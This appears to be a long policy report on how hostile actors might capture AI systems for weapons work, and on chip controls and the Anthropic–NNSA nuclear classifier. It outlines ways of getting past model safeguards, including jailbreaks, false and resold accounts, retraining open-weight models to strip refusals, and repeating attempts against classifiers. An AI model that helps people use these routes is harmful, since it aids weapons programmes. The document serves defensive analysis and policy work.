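# Keeping AI Systems out of the Hands of Hostile Actors Seeking Nuclear and Other Weapons

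## Who might capture an AI system, how, and for what weapons

Advanced AI systems such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT can write software, explain scientific papers and work through long engineering tasks with little supervision. The companies that build them mostly sell access over the internet, and they refuse it to some countries and for some purposes, including weapons work. Governments also impose export controls, which require a licence before listed goods, software or knowledge can go to foreign countries or foreign nationals. Some people who are refused access get it anyway. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company broke up between December 2025 and August 2026, including a Russian freelance team writing software for attack drones and a researcher in China building a tool for suppressing air defences.

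Capture means gaining working use of an AI system that its developer or a government meant to deny to the actor. It includes renting an account under a false name, which gives access only while the account lasts, as well as stealing a copy of the model, which gives permanent access. A threat actor is any state, group or person who tries to use an AI system for harm.

### Five routes to capture

Stealing a model's weights is the most complete form of capture. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer. No company can then ban the user or read the conversations. The safeguard against theft is information security around the developer's machines and staff, which *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) proposed for this purpose. RAND, an American research institute, grades such protection from SL1 to SL5.

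False and resold accounts cost far less. Anthropic found proxy services that open thousands of accounts with invented identities and stolen payment cards, then sell access to customers in countries Anthropic does not serve. One reseller had more than a dozen unrelated customers. Developers respond with regional blocks, identity checks, monitoring and bans. Bans alone do not hold for long. In May 2026, Anthropic banned a platform that served virologists, but the operator regained access within days.

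Someone who gets an account still faces a model that refuses many weapons requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. Developers train models to resist such inputs. They also add classifiers, AI systems that sort conversations (for example into harmless and concerning) so that the developer can block or review some of them. Both measures depend on the content of a conversation, and much weapons work looks innocent. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude for price requests, tender papers and supplier searches, each mundane by itself. Anthropic concluded from its cases on toxin research that a classifier cannot reliably identify intent in highly technical fields with both civilian and military uses. The company now thinks it can safely offer the most advanced biological capabilities only to users it has vetted. That approach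 depends on who is asking rather than what they ask, which brings back the problem of false accounts.

Distillation is the training of one model on another's outputs so that it gains some of the other's abilities. Developers routinely and legitimately do this with their own models. Covert distillation depends on false accounts and large numbers of queries. ThePrint reported that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to the Chinese company Alibaba, from over 3,500 accounts that Anthropic called fraudulent. The main safeguard is to detect and cut off mass querying. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also lists watermarks and model fingerprints, which could help a developer prove that someone copied its model but would not recover the copy.

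Hostile actors can also use open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It is debatable whether a download counts as capture, since a developer who publishes weights denies them to nobody, although its licence may forbid weapons work and a government may want to keep the model from a particular country. In practice, the route matters either way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that the best open-weight models tend to trail the leading closed ones by only several months. *The Open-Weight Paradox* recounts a UK AI Security Institute finding that a few dozen training examples can strip out a model's safeguards in minutes. Safeguards for this route therefore have to come before release, because afterwards there is, in the words of *Beyond the Binary* (2026), "no undo button." Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training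 data, make the model harder to retrain, test it, or decide not to publish it.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* objects that closed models share the weakness, since researchers in 2024 removed safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo through a retraining service that OpenAI sold. The objection is sound, but a company can withdraw such a service, an option it doesn't have with a model that people have already downloaded.

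The most important distinction here is whether the developer or someone else runs the model. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, sorts current safeguards into five kinds: data filtering, training after the initial phase, monitoring, access control, and evaluation before deployment. Monitoring and access control stop working once a hostile actor has the model's weights. Actors also combine models from different sources, and one developer's strict filter protects only that developer's system. The Chinese air-defence researcher ran a self-hosted model alongside Claude, and the virologists' platform used a competitor's more permissive model for prompts that Claude would refuse.

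### Three kinds of actor

Of the nine states with nuclear weapons, Russia and China are the obvious rivals for an American developer. Both have fissile material, tested designs and intelligence services that can mount a long operation to steal model weights. They already know how to build nuclear weapons, but AI could speed up their work. Participants at a roundtable described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) thought that AI might automate parts of nuclear weapons research, particularly simulations of explosions and of how warheads age. Russia and China can also train their own models, so denying them American ones would probably delay them more than stop them.

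States seeking or expanding an arsenal have industry and trained engineers but face sanctions and surveillance. North Korea is one of the nine nuclear-armed states and is building more weapons. Iran has no nuclear weapon and denies wanting one; Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear facilities in 2025. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) describes such states using three strategies from the political scientist Vipin Narang. A state can hedge, building up technical ability under cover of a civilian programme; hide a weapons programme; or sprint openly for the bomb. AI looks most useful for hiding, because a programme that needs fewer specialists and foreign consultants leaves fewer traces.

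Armed groups without a state's industry have no plants to make fissile material and little prospect of building them, so their nuclear options are limited to stealing material or sabotaging a facility. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, treats cyber, biological and chemical attacks as the credible concerns and does not include nuclear attack. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the expected effect of AI on extremists as "cumulative rather than revolutionary."

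The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports six cases of Claude being misused for conventional weapons, including one by a cell in northern Yemen that ran three rocket and missile programmes. A commentary in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should give conventional threats about the same weight as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. War on the Rocks (2026) suggests that they have not done so because national security thinkers focus by default on competition between states, and AI companies have commercial and political reasons to do the same.

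### What a nuclear weapon requires

A nuclear weapon requires fissile material, a design, the means to build the weapon, and a missile, aircraft or other system to deliver it. The main obstacle is the fissile material, which is enriched uranium or plutonium.

In an essay for the Federation of American Scientists roundtable, nuclear policy scholar Ankit Panda writes that the Manhattan Project's scientists understood before the first test in 1945 that protecting any single "secret" would not keep the bomb from spreading. The physics was becoming common knowledge, and a determined state could master the engineering. But only two isotopes are suitable for the core of a weapon, and producing either in quantity takes a large industrial effort. International control therefore rests on accounting for material. Inspectors check that a country without nuclear weapons has diverted none of the nuclear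 material it declares.

Producing fissile material is the hardest stage of building a nuclear weapon and also the hardest to conceal. Enrichment and reprocessing plants need large infrastructure or give off detectable emissions, as Allison and Herzog point out, whereas the final assembly of a weapon can take place in small laboratories.

| Requirement | Where AI could plausibly help | What it could not replace |
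|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Plant modelling, procurement paperwork, cyber intrusion | Raw material, reactors, enrichment or reprocessing plants |
| Design | Explaining published science, simulation, standing in for some specialists | Reliable data and physical testing |
| Manufacture | Engineering software, planning, fault-finding | Machine tools, controlled materials, practised workers |
| Delivery system | Guidance software, flight simulation, analysis of tests | Engines, propellant, airframes, test ranges |

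The evidence of recent change is strongest for delivery systems. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in an interview in Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) that models have become noticeably better in a year at optimising drone and missile software. This can reduce engineering labour, a real cost in any missile programme, but it does not supply hardware such as a rocket motor.

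How far AI could replace weapons specialists is in dispute. Much of their skill is tacit knowledge, learned at the bench and rarely written down. Allison and Herzog think that language models may compress this knowledge, and that in the worst case the leading systems could rival whole design teams within a few years. They also report the contrary view of a scholar named Montgomery, that states have often struggled to absorb new technologies into their nuclear programmes because the technologies were complex and the institutions weak. Allison and Herzog reply that general-purpose AI is already everywhere, so most states have people who know how to use it. This shows that adoption will be easy, but their worst case depends on models teaching knowledge that was never written down, which the reply does not address.

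AI could also weaken the material obstacle indirectly, by making plants harder to find. Allison and Herzog express this as an index, RAI(*t*) = P(*t*) − D(*t*), where P is a proliferator's ability to evade detection at time *t* and D is the world's ability to detect. They start P at 20 and D at 50, so the index begins at −30, well in favour of detection. P then climbs along an S-shaped curve, driven by commercial AI, while D rises in steps, usually after a scandal such as the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991. If the index turned positive, hiding would be more likely to succeed than fail. Allison and Herzog chose the starting values themselves and call the index a heuristic, so it cannot be used to predict when the sign might change. It does show why it matters whether inspectors adopt new tools as quickly as the people they inspect.

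An actor that cannot produce nuclear material would have to steal it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that held workshops with nuclear security experts, concluded in *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) that AI could help such an actor plan the theft, break into computer systems and deceive staff more quickly. The thieves would still have to get past guards and into locked vaults.

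### Measuring uplift

Uplift is how much more an actor can do with AI than with the means already available. Anthropic assesses it by speed, scale and depth. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard test, an uplift study, in which people attempt a task with an AI model and researchers compare their results with a baseline such as internet access without AI.

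"Uplift" means little without a baseline for comparison. A model that correctly explains nuclear fission gives no uplift, because a library book explains it too. The right baseline depends on the actor. It may be textbooks and a search engine for an armed group, while for a state it includes salaried engineers. A model that does the work of ten engineers adds little for a government that employs thousands. When Anthropic examined the exchanges of a researcher who was planning risky experiments on bird flu, it judged that the help was mainly clerical, partly because its classifiers had confined the researcher to its weakest models.

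Some invented numbers show how AI uplift interacts with the difficulty of obtaining fissile material. Suppose an armed group has a 1 in 1,000 chance of obtaining the material and, if it does, a 1 in 5 chance of turning it into a working weapon. If AI raises the second figure to 3 in 5, the group's overall chance triples, but only from 0.02% to 0.06%. Suppose AI also raises the chance that a state already holding the material builds a working weapon from 80% to 95%. This is a relative increase of less than a fifth, but an absolute increase of 15 percentage points. Because people could cite the tripling to argue that AI is transforming nuclear risk, or the 0.04-point increase to dismiss the risk, they should specify which actor they mean.

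Bengio and colleagues define marginal risk as the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose, so the baseline moves as new models come out. Each release in a series can therefore add almost no risk while the total rises substantially. A baseline fixed before capable models existed would capture that rise, but it would overstate what withholding any single model could now achieve.

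### What "near-total" would mean

A near-total safeguard is a measure, or a set of measures, that would stop practically every attempt at capture by a determined actor. If a safeguard stops 99% of attempts and an actor makes 100 independent ones, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. To hold that chance to 1%, the safeguard would have to stop about 99.99% of attempts. Real attempts are not independent. An actor who finds a gap will use it again, which increases the risk, while a clumsy failure may alert the developer. The share of test prompts that a classifier blocks does not alone show whether it meets a near-total standard, because an actor can try again with another account.

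Nuclear weapons call for a stricter standard of prevention than ordinary crime because a single success can destroy a city, and that harm can't be undone. A bank that stops 99 in 100 fraudulent payments is doing well, and it can refund the customer it failed. Panda compares the 1945 raid in which more than 300 bombers burned Tokyo with the destruction of Hiroshima that year by one aircraft carrying one bomb. Deterrence, which restrains states, would also do little to restrain a group with no territory to threaten. Nuclear security already follows a similar principle. As the Frontier Model Forum describes it, the most sensitive targets get the most stringent protection, in several independent layers, so that no single failure is enough for an attack to succeed.

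The same experts suggest that, since access to material is the bottleneck, it may make more sense to concentrate on testing and strengthening the protection of nuclear sites than on what AI models can do. This is the best argument against relying entirely on AI developers. It seems right for an armed group, which would still have to get the material whatever a model explained. It is less persuasive for a state that already has the material, because the remaining barriers then matter more. A filter strict enough to catch every disguised request will also turn away reactor engineers, medical physicists and students.

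Any claim to have met the standard would have to cover the whole system. Frontier Model Forum guidance on safeguards describes attempts to estimate residual risk, the risk left once controls are in place, by examining individual controls, their combined effect and the security of the surrounding infrastructure. An estimate for capture would have to cover all five routes, because a determined actor needs only one.

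## The proposal to control advanced AI like nuclear material

Controls on fissile material have done more than secrecy to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, so people who worry about AI have looked for an ingredient of AI that governments could control in the same way. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the fullest national security version of the idea, proposing that governments treat advanced AI chips much as they treat enriched uranium. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data.

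### Why deter rivals but deny terrorists

Hendrycks and colleagues start from the claim that AI will let small groups do damage that once took a state. Their example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 with sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, despite its limited expertise. They think a similar group with AI guidance could do far worse, above all with an engineered pathogen. Their other main concern is cyberattacks on power grids and water systems. They discuss nuclear weapons mostly as an example of how to control something dangerous, so their argument does not depend on terrorists being able to enrich uranium.

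The next premise is that AI often helps attackers more than defenders. If wide access helped defenders at least as much, restricting it could do more harm than good. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a new virus can spread faster than anyone can develop a cure, and that utilities run software that goes unpatched for years or even decades. They concede that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, resists attack better. They would restrict a dual-use technology (one with both civilian and military uses) when it favours offence and the harm could be catastrophic, and share it freely when it favours defence.

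Deterrence works better on governments than on terrorists, who often have no territory to lose and may be willing to die. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want to limit what "rogue actors" can do rather than rely on threats. They count both terrorists and small pariah states as rogue actors, and grouping the two is the weakest step in the argument. North Korea's government wants to survive, so the threat of retaliation gives it a good reason not to use its nuclear weapons. But that threat didn't stop it from building them. Because deterrence does much less to stop a state from acquiring weapons than from using them, there is a case for denying AI to such a state even if its leaders are rational.

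The last premise is that rival powers share an interest in keeping dangerous technology from hostile actors. The United States cooperated with the Soviet Union and China on nuclear, chemical and biological arms out of self-preservation. After the Soviet collapse, it also paid to secure enriched uranium and chemical weapons in Russia under the Nunn–Lugar programme. Hendrycks and colleagues think the United States could likewise encourage China to keep track of its AI chips, because a terrorist with a pathogen would threaten both countries.

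Hendrycks and colleagues propose that the great powers deter each other through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state seemed close to building an AI that could dominate the others, or that it might fail to control, its rivals would sabotage the project. They would start with spying and covert tampering, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a late resort. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is already the default situation, because large data centres are so hard to protect. Burying one could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction. In a paper collected in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even human-level AI will not end the great powers' vulnerability to each other's nuclear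 weapons, though it could put weapons of mass destruction within reach of many more actors. If he is right, great powers have less reason to sabotage each other's projects, but the case for keeping AI from terrorists is stronger and does not depend on MAIM.

### Chips, weights and safeguards

Hendrycks and colleagues propose three ways to keep AI capabilities from rogue actors. One is compute security ("compute" is processing power), which means knowing where advanced AI chips are and stopping people from smuggling them. It follows the precedent of controls on weapons ingredients. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group coordinate export controls on nuclear materials and technology, and members of the Australia Group do the same for chemical and biological agents.

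Information security protects model weights and research ideas. The precedent is that governments vet and monitor the people who know nuclear weapon designs, and biologists do not openly share protocols for making bioweapons. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that companies restrict access to weights and watch for insider threats, while governments help vet staff and share intelligence about hackers. They also want an international ban on publishing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

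They do not aim to keep weights from the strongest states. They call that level of security implausible because reaching it could take years and would drive away talent. They write that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. This is a large concession, because it means they accept one of the most serious forms of capture, theft by a rival power, and rely on deterrence to deal with the consequences.

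The approach that Hendrycks and colleagues call AI security adds "circuit breakers" to the usual refusal training and filters. These interrupt the model when its internal processing relates to weapons. AI security follows the precedent of companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA and chemical plants that automatically inject a neutraliser when someone draws off a hazardous substance without authorisation. Hendrycks and colleagues also propose verifying the identities of customers in sensitive fields. Governments would test the safeguards, because much of the relevant weapons knowledge is classified. Developers would be partly liable for catastrophic misuse.

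Hendrycks and colleagues report that some systems withstood tens of thousands of attempts before anyone got around their safeguards. That would exhaust most individuals, but a state can automate its attempts. Identity checks therefore matter because they require a new identity for each new attempt, though this will be less of an obstacle once resellers bring down the price of false accounts.

### How chip tracking would work

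Chips look like the best equivalent of uranium because they are physical and few companies can make the advanced ones. Hendrycks and colleagues add that compute largely determines what a model can do, citing a correlation of more than 95% between the compute used to train a model and its score on standard tests. But the correlation is about training, and anyone who steals or downloads a finished model avoids that expense.

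The proposed inventory would start with sellers of high-end chips, who would apply for a licence identifying the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Buyers with a good record could be exempt as long as they reported every resale or relocation. Enforcement officers would then visit data centres and compare the chips on site with the declared inventory, and tamper-evident cameras would monitor the chips between visits. Satellite images would help officers find undeclared data centres. When an owner declared chips broken or obsolete, officials would verify their disposal to prevent their sale on the black market.

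Chips can also report on themselves, which uranium cannot. One method measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a server at a known place. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the answer takes *t* seconds to come back, the chip can be no further away than

*d* = *ct*/2,

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 km per second. An answer within 2 milliseconds puts the chip within 300 km of the server, or about 200 km if the signal goes through optical fibre, where light is slower. A smuggler can delay the answer and make the chip look more distant, but cannot make it look closer. Several servers together can place a chip to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, by Hendrycks and colleagues' estimate, which is usually enough to establish the country. The method also needs proof that the answer came from the right chip, normally a cryptographic key that nobody can extract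 from the hardware.

A location report is useful only if someone acts on it, or responds when it doesn't arrive. Hendrycks and colleagues would therefore also make chips renew a digital licence at regular intervals. A chip would stop working if it failed to renew, either because its licence had expired or because someone had moved or tampered with the chip. The proposal would also limit which chips could connect to each other, so that smugglers could not easily assemble a large cluster from small shipments. Firmware (the code closest to the hardware) could carry out many of these functions, and some existing chips, such as Nvidia's H100, already have security features to build on.

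Proponents of the firmware measures do not claim that any of these measures would be watertight. Their stated aim is to supplement export controls by reducing the expected number of working smuggled chips, which falls short of a near-total safeguard.

### Smuggling and American rules in late 2026

Smugglers have moved chips in bulk. In March 2026, the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally diverting $2.5 billion worth of American servers and advanced AI technology to China, according to Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026). The figure is provisional, because charges are not convictions and Sputnik is a Russian state outlet summarising American news. If the full amount went on eight-chip servers at $300,000 each, it would have bought about 8,300 servers containing about 67,000 chips. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2025 that developers train cutting-edge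 models on tens of thousands of chips.

To illustrate the problem, Hendrycks and colleagues imagined a facility in Singapore that buys chips under a valid licence and reroutes them to China. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, now faces allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. It runs data centres and is a major customer of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also cites a New York Times report that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former Megaspeed executive was a Chinese intelligence asset. The affair strengthened demands in Congress for stricter chip controls.

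Customers can use chips without possessing them, because data centres rent them out over the internet. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs most export controls, released a rule on this remote access. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the centre will give certain companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a regulatory measure of computing power (roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips). The companies are those with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or any of 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

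Data centres already serving such companies have 90 days from the rule's effective date to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because chips sent there may be diverted. American companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt from this requirement. The rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government never enforced.

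The threshold suits a policy aimed at large Chinese developers but does little to restrict small users. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, and even very large open-weight models fit on one or two eight-chip servers. A weapons programme that rented that much computing power would use about 2% of the permitted amount.

Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, which would require exported chips to carry a mechanism that shows whether someone has diverted them. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected in March 2026 that the tracking mandates were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip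 Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Three companies that develop location technology have endorsed the bill, though they would profit from it.

The version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, and obliges it to do so only "to the maximum extent practicable." Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that location signals are just one of the permitted mechanisms. Commerce could require "periodic" audits instead, and a smuggler who knows when the auditors are coming can move the evidence. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the objection is sensible, and nuclear inspectors make short-notice visits for the same reason. The bill also requires only that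 diversion be detected, while Hendrycks and colleagues want diverted chips to shut down.

By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act on chip sales to China and the Match Act on chipmaking equipment. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the three measures still needed final passage, though Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Nvidia said it had already stopped selling licensed H200 chips, the most advanced it could legally ship to China.

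These measures use the tools of *Superintelligence Strategy* for a somewhat different purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues hope China will help keep chips from terrorists, but American law mainly targets China. The two aims can coexist, as they did in the Cold War, but China may be reluctant to share its chip inventories with a government that would use them to enforce an embargo against it.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

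In *AI and the A-bomb*, an analysis in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Klyman and Piliero (2024) accept the nuclear analogy for chips. A bomb and an advanced AI model both need finite physical inputs that few actors can obtain, and the United States and China together control more than two thirds of the world's supply of computing power. But nuclear exports are large and hard to hide, whereas a published model can spread without anything physical crossing a border.

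| | Fissile material | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Material that inspectors can weigh | Hardware that inspectors can count | A computer file |
| Making more | Enrichment or reprocessing plants | Highly specialised factories | Copying the file |
| Sign of theft | Some is missing | Some are missing | The owner still has the original |
| Recovery | Ends the thief's access | Ends the thief's access | Other copies may remain |

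Nuclear accounting detects missing material. The same method could work for chips, but it cannot work for model weights because a thief can copy the file and leave the original in place. Protecting weights therefore requires stopping copies from leaving.

Klyman and Piliero also argue that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and military use, while an AI system that helps design a drug could also help make a neurotoxin. They draw the nuclear line too sharply, since centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material, and France reprocesses spent fuel commercially. Inspectors keep careful accounts because of this ambiguity. AI is still the harder case, because inspectors can measure how enriched uranium is but have no comparable way to measure the purpose of a conversation. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* makes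 the broader objection that AI is too general a technology for the nuclear model to fit.

Another difference is that governments built nuclear weapons and kept control of them, while companies lead AI development. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable machine learning models from companies in 2023 and two from governments. A chief executive therefore usually decides whether to release a powerful model to the public. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* points out that nuclear weapons have no counterpart to such a release.

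### The record of nuclear nonproliferation

Even if AI were exactly like nuclear material, controlling it the same way could only be expected to work as well as nuclear controls have. The American journal Foreign Affairs published an article on that record in September 2026. Minval Politika published a Russian translation, *Foreign Affairs*, and Digi24 published a Romanian summary, *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*. President Kennedy predicted in 1963 that 15 to 25 states would become nuclear powers within a decade. Today there are nine. Nearly every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries renounce the bomb and accept inspections. People usually credit the treaty and its inspectors for the limited spread of nuclear weapons.

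The article gives much of the credit to other causes. South Korea and Taiwan stopped under heavy American pressure, and Libya under American and British pressure. Israeli air strikes destroyed the programmes of Iraq and Syria. The cost deterred Sweden and Switzerland. Argentina and Brazil changed course after becoming democracies, and South Africa dismantled six finished warheads as apartheid ended. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan got the bomb because they were determined to have it and could withstand the pressure.

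Of these fourteen countries, ten have no bomb today and four do. The list does not cover every nuclear programme, but a failure rate of more than a quarter is far from the near-total standard. The four countries with the bomb were also the most determined to get it, and safeguards matter most against such states.

Smugglers also weakened nuclear controls. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s and used them in Pakistan's weapons programme. His supply network later sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which helped expose the network. Khan's customers needed thousands of precisely made parts as well as designs, and the parts had to travel by sea. Someone selling stolen model weights would not need to ship anything, although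 the buyer would still need chips to run them.

Critics of the analogy suggest different priorities. Klyman and Piliero would concentrate on norms of behaviour, such as a joint American and Chinese promise to limit the use of AI in influence operations. Their model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the American and Soviet navies restrained their manoeuvres without giving up any ships. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI at home is more urgent than designing international frameworks. Norms may restrain a government that wants others to keep the same promise, but they do nothing to stop a terrorist group, the main threat discussed in *Superintelligence Strategy*.

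The proponents' best answer to the nuclear record is that they want to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists and small pariah states, and do not promise to stop determined great powers. No terrorist group has ever acquired a nuclear weapon. Hendrycks and colleagues expect each layer of defence to have holes, so they rely on several layers to cover each other's gaps. They compare mainly chips to uranium, and address the copying of weights with security and a ban on the most dangerous releases. Their answer works for terrorists but less well for pariah states, since one of them, North Korea, has nuclear weapons.

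The reply also overlooks that training a model takes far more chips than running one. If inspectors could account for 99.99% of a million advanced chips, the hundred missing ones would be far too few to train a leading model, but they could run six copies of a very large one at sixteen chips per copy. Chip tracking can therefore be fairly useful for controlling who builds the most advanced systems, but much less useful for controlling who uses an existing model. If that model is open-weight, an actor needs only a few untracked chips to run it.

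## The filter for nuclear weapons conversations built with the US government

Limits on chips do little to control who uses a model that already exists. The companies that run the models can do more, because they can see what their customers ask. But they need the government's help to know which questions about nuclear weapons are dangerous. In April 2024 Anthropic began testing Claude with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear stockpile. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier that the two had built together to tell conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy.

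### Why a company cannot judge nuclear risk alone

A developer worried about biological weapons can hire virologists to question its model and grade the answers. Few people can grade answers about nuclear weapons, because much of the relevant knowledge is secret. American law also makes it risky for a private company to check such answers by itself.

Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that restricted data, a category of information about nuclear weapons, is secret under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 from the moment anyone creates it, even a student working alone. Most other government secrets become secret only when an official classifies them. Anyone who communicates restricted data with reason to believe that it will be used to injure the United States can go to prison. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop a disclosure before it happens.

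In the best-known case, from 1979, the writer Howard Morland used interviews and public sources to write an article for the magazine *The Progressive* on how a hydrogen bomb works. The Department of Energy sued, arguing that setting out certain concepts together for the first time was dangerous, even if the underlying science was public. A federal judge temporarily blocked publication. The government dropped the case later that year after a newspaper printed similar material, so no higher court ruled on the doctrine.

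Zhang and Henderson think that the same reasoning could cover an AI model that pieces together weapons information from public sources. In their reading, the judge inferred from the danger of the information alone that the publisher had reason to expect harm. A developer that has publicly warned about nuclear risks from AI would find it hard to claim it was unaware of them. A preliminary ruling from 1979 is weak evidence of what a court would do to an AI company, but it is enough to make the company's lawyers cautious.

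Suppose an Anthropic employee got Claude to produce a plausible weapons detail. Without access to the classified information, the employee could not tell whether the detail was right. If it was, the transcript might be restricted data, and sending it to a colleague to check would be legally risky.

The Act may also leave the federal government as the only regulator of nuclear risks from AI. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB-1047, a bill to make developers liable for mass casualties from weapons that their models helped create. The governor vetoed it, but Zhang and Henderson argue that the Act might have overridden its nuclear provisions anyway.

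### From secret tests to a classifier

The NNSA began with red teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. Its staff tested Claude 3 Sonnet and then Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a leading AI model. Anthropic made the work public in Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) but did not disclose what the testers had found. The secrecy is understandable because a list of the weapons questions that Claude answered well would help people seeking nuclear weapons, but outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the NNSA found a serious danger or none.

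After a year of red teaming, the partners started work on a way to detect misuse. Anthropic's technical post on the classifier describes the process:

1. NNSA staff used what they had learned to write a list of nuclear risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation concerns weapons development. They wrote it at a classification level that allowed them to share it with Anthropic.
2. Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier.
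3. Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA and generated hundreds of artificial ones, some concerning and some harmless. It ran them through the classifier.
4. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic made changes in response, and the partners repeated the cycle.
5. Anthropic switched the classifier on for a percentage of real Claude traffic.

The NNSA could not share classified material, and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations, so they used artificial prompts to check each other's work.

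To share the list, the NNSA would have had to leave out any indicator whose inclusion would reveal a secret, so the classifier may be weakest on the most sensitive subjects. The agency could make up for some of this by checking the results against what it knows, but only for the prompts in the test.

Anthropic compares the classifier to an email spam filter, which keeps junk out of the inbox. But in the post, Anthropic describes monitoring and does not say that an alert stops Claude from replying. If alerts don't stop replies, a user could receive a dangerous answer before anyone reviewed the conversation. Monitoring is more useful against a long project, because the company can ban the account partway through.

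### What the 96% figure measures

In preliminary testing, the classifier labelled 96.2% of the artificial conversations correctly. It caught 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries and raised no false alarms. Anthropic used more than 300 prompts to validate the classifier, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

These percentages reveal the make-up of the test. The only mistakes were harmful conversations that the classifier missed. If *h* is the harmful share of the test, then

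0.052*h* = 0.038, so *h* ≈ 0.73.

About 73% of the test conversations were therefore harmful. In a test of 300, about 219 prompts would be harmful and 81 harmless, and the filter would miss 11 of the harmful ones.

The 96% accuracy applies only to this unusual mix of prompts. If half the prompts had been harmful, the same classifier would have scored 97.4%. On real traffic, where nearly everything is harmless, accuracy is close to meaningless because a classifier that never flagged anything would be right almost every time.

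The filter raised no false alarms on 81 harmless prompts, but its true false alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At the same confidence level, its detection rate could be anywhere from about 91% to 97%. Both ranges account only for chance in a small sample and assume that real conversations resemble the test.

That assumption is doubtful. Anthropic says its artificial data provided "clear examples of harmful and benign exchanges" and that real traffic turned out more complex. Someone hiding a weapons programme will try to keep their conversations from looking clearly harmful. The post also doesn't say whether the final figures came from prompts that Anthropic had kept apart while refining the classifier. If not, the figures probably overstate how well the classifier works.

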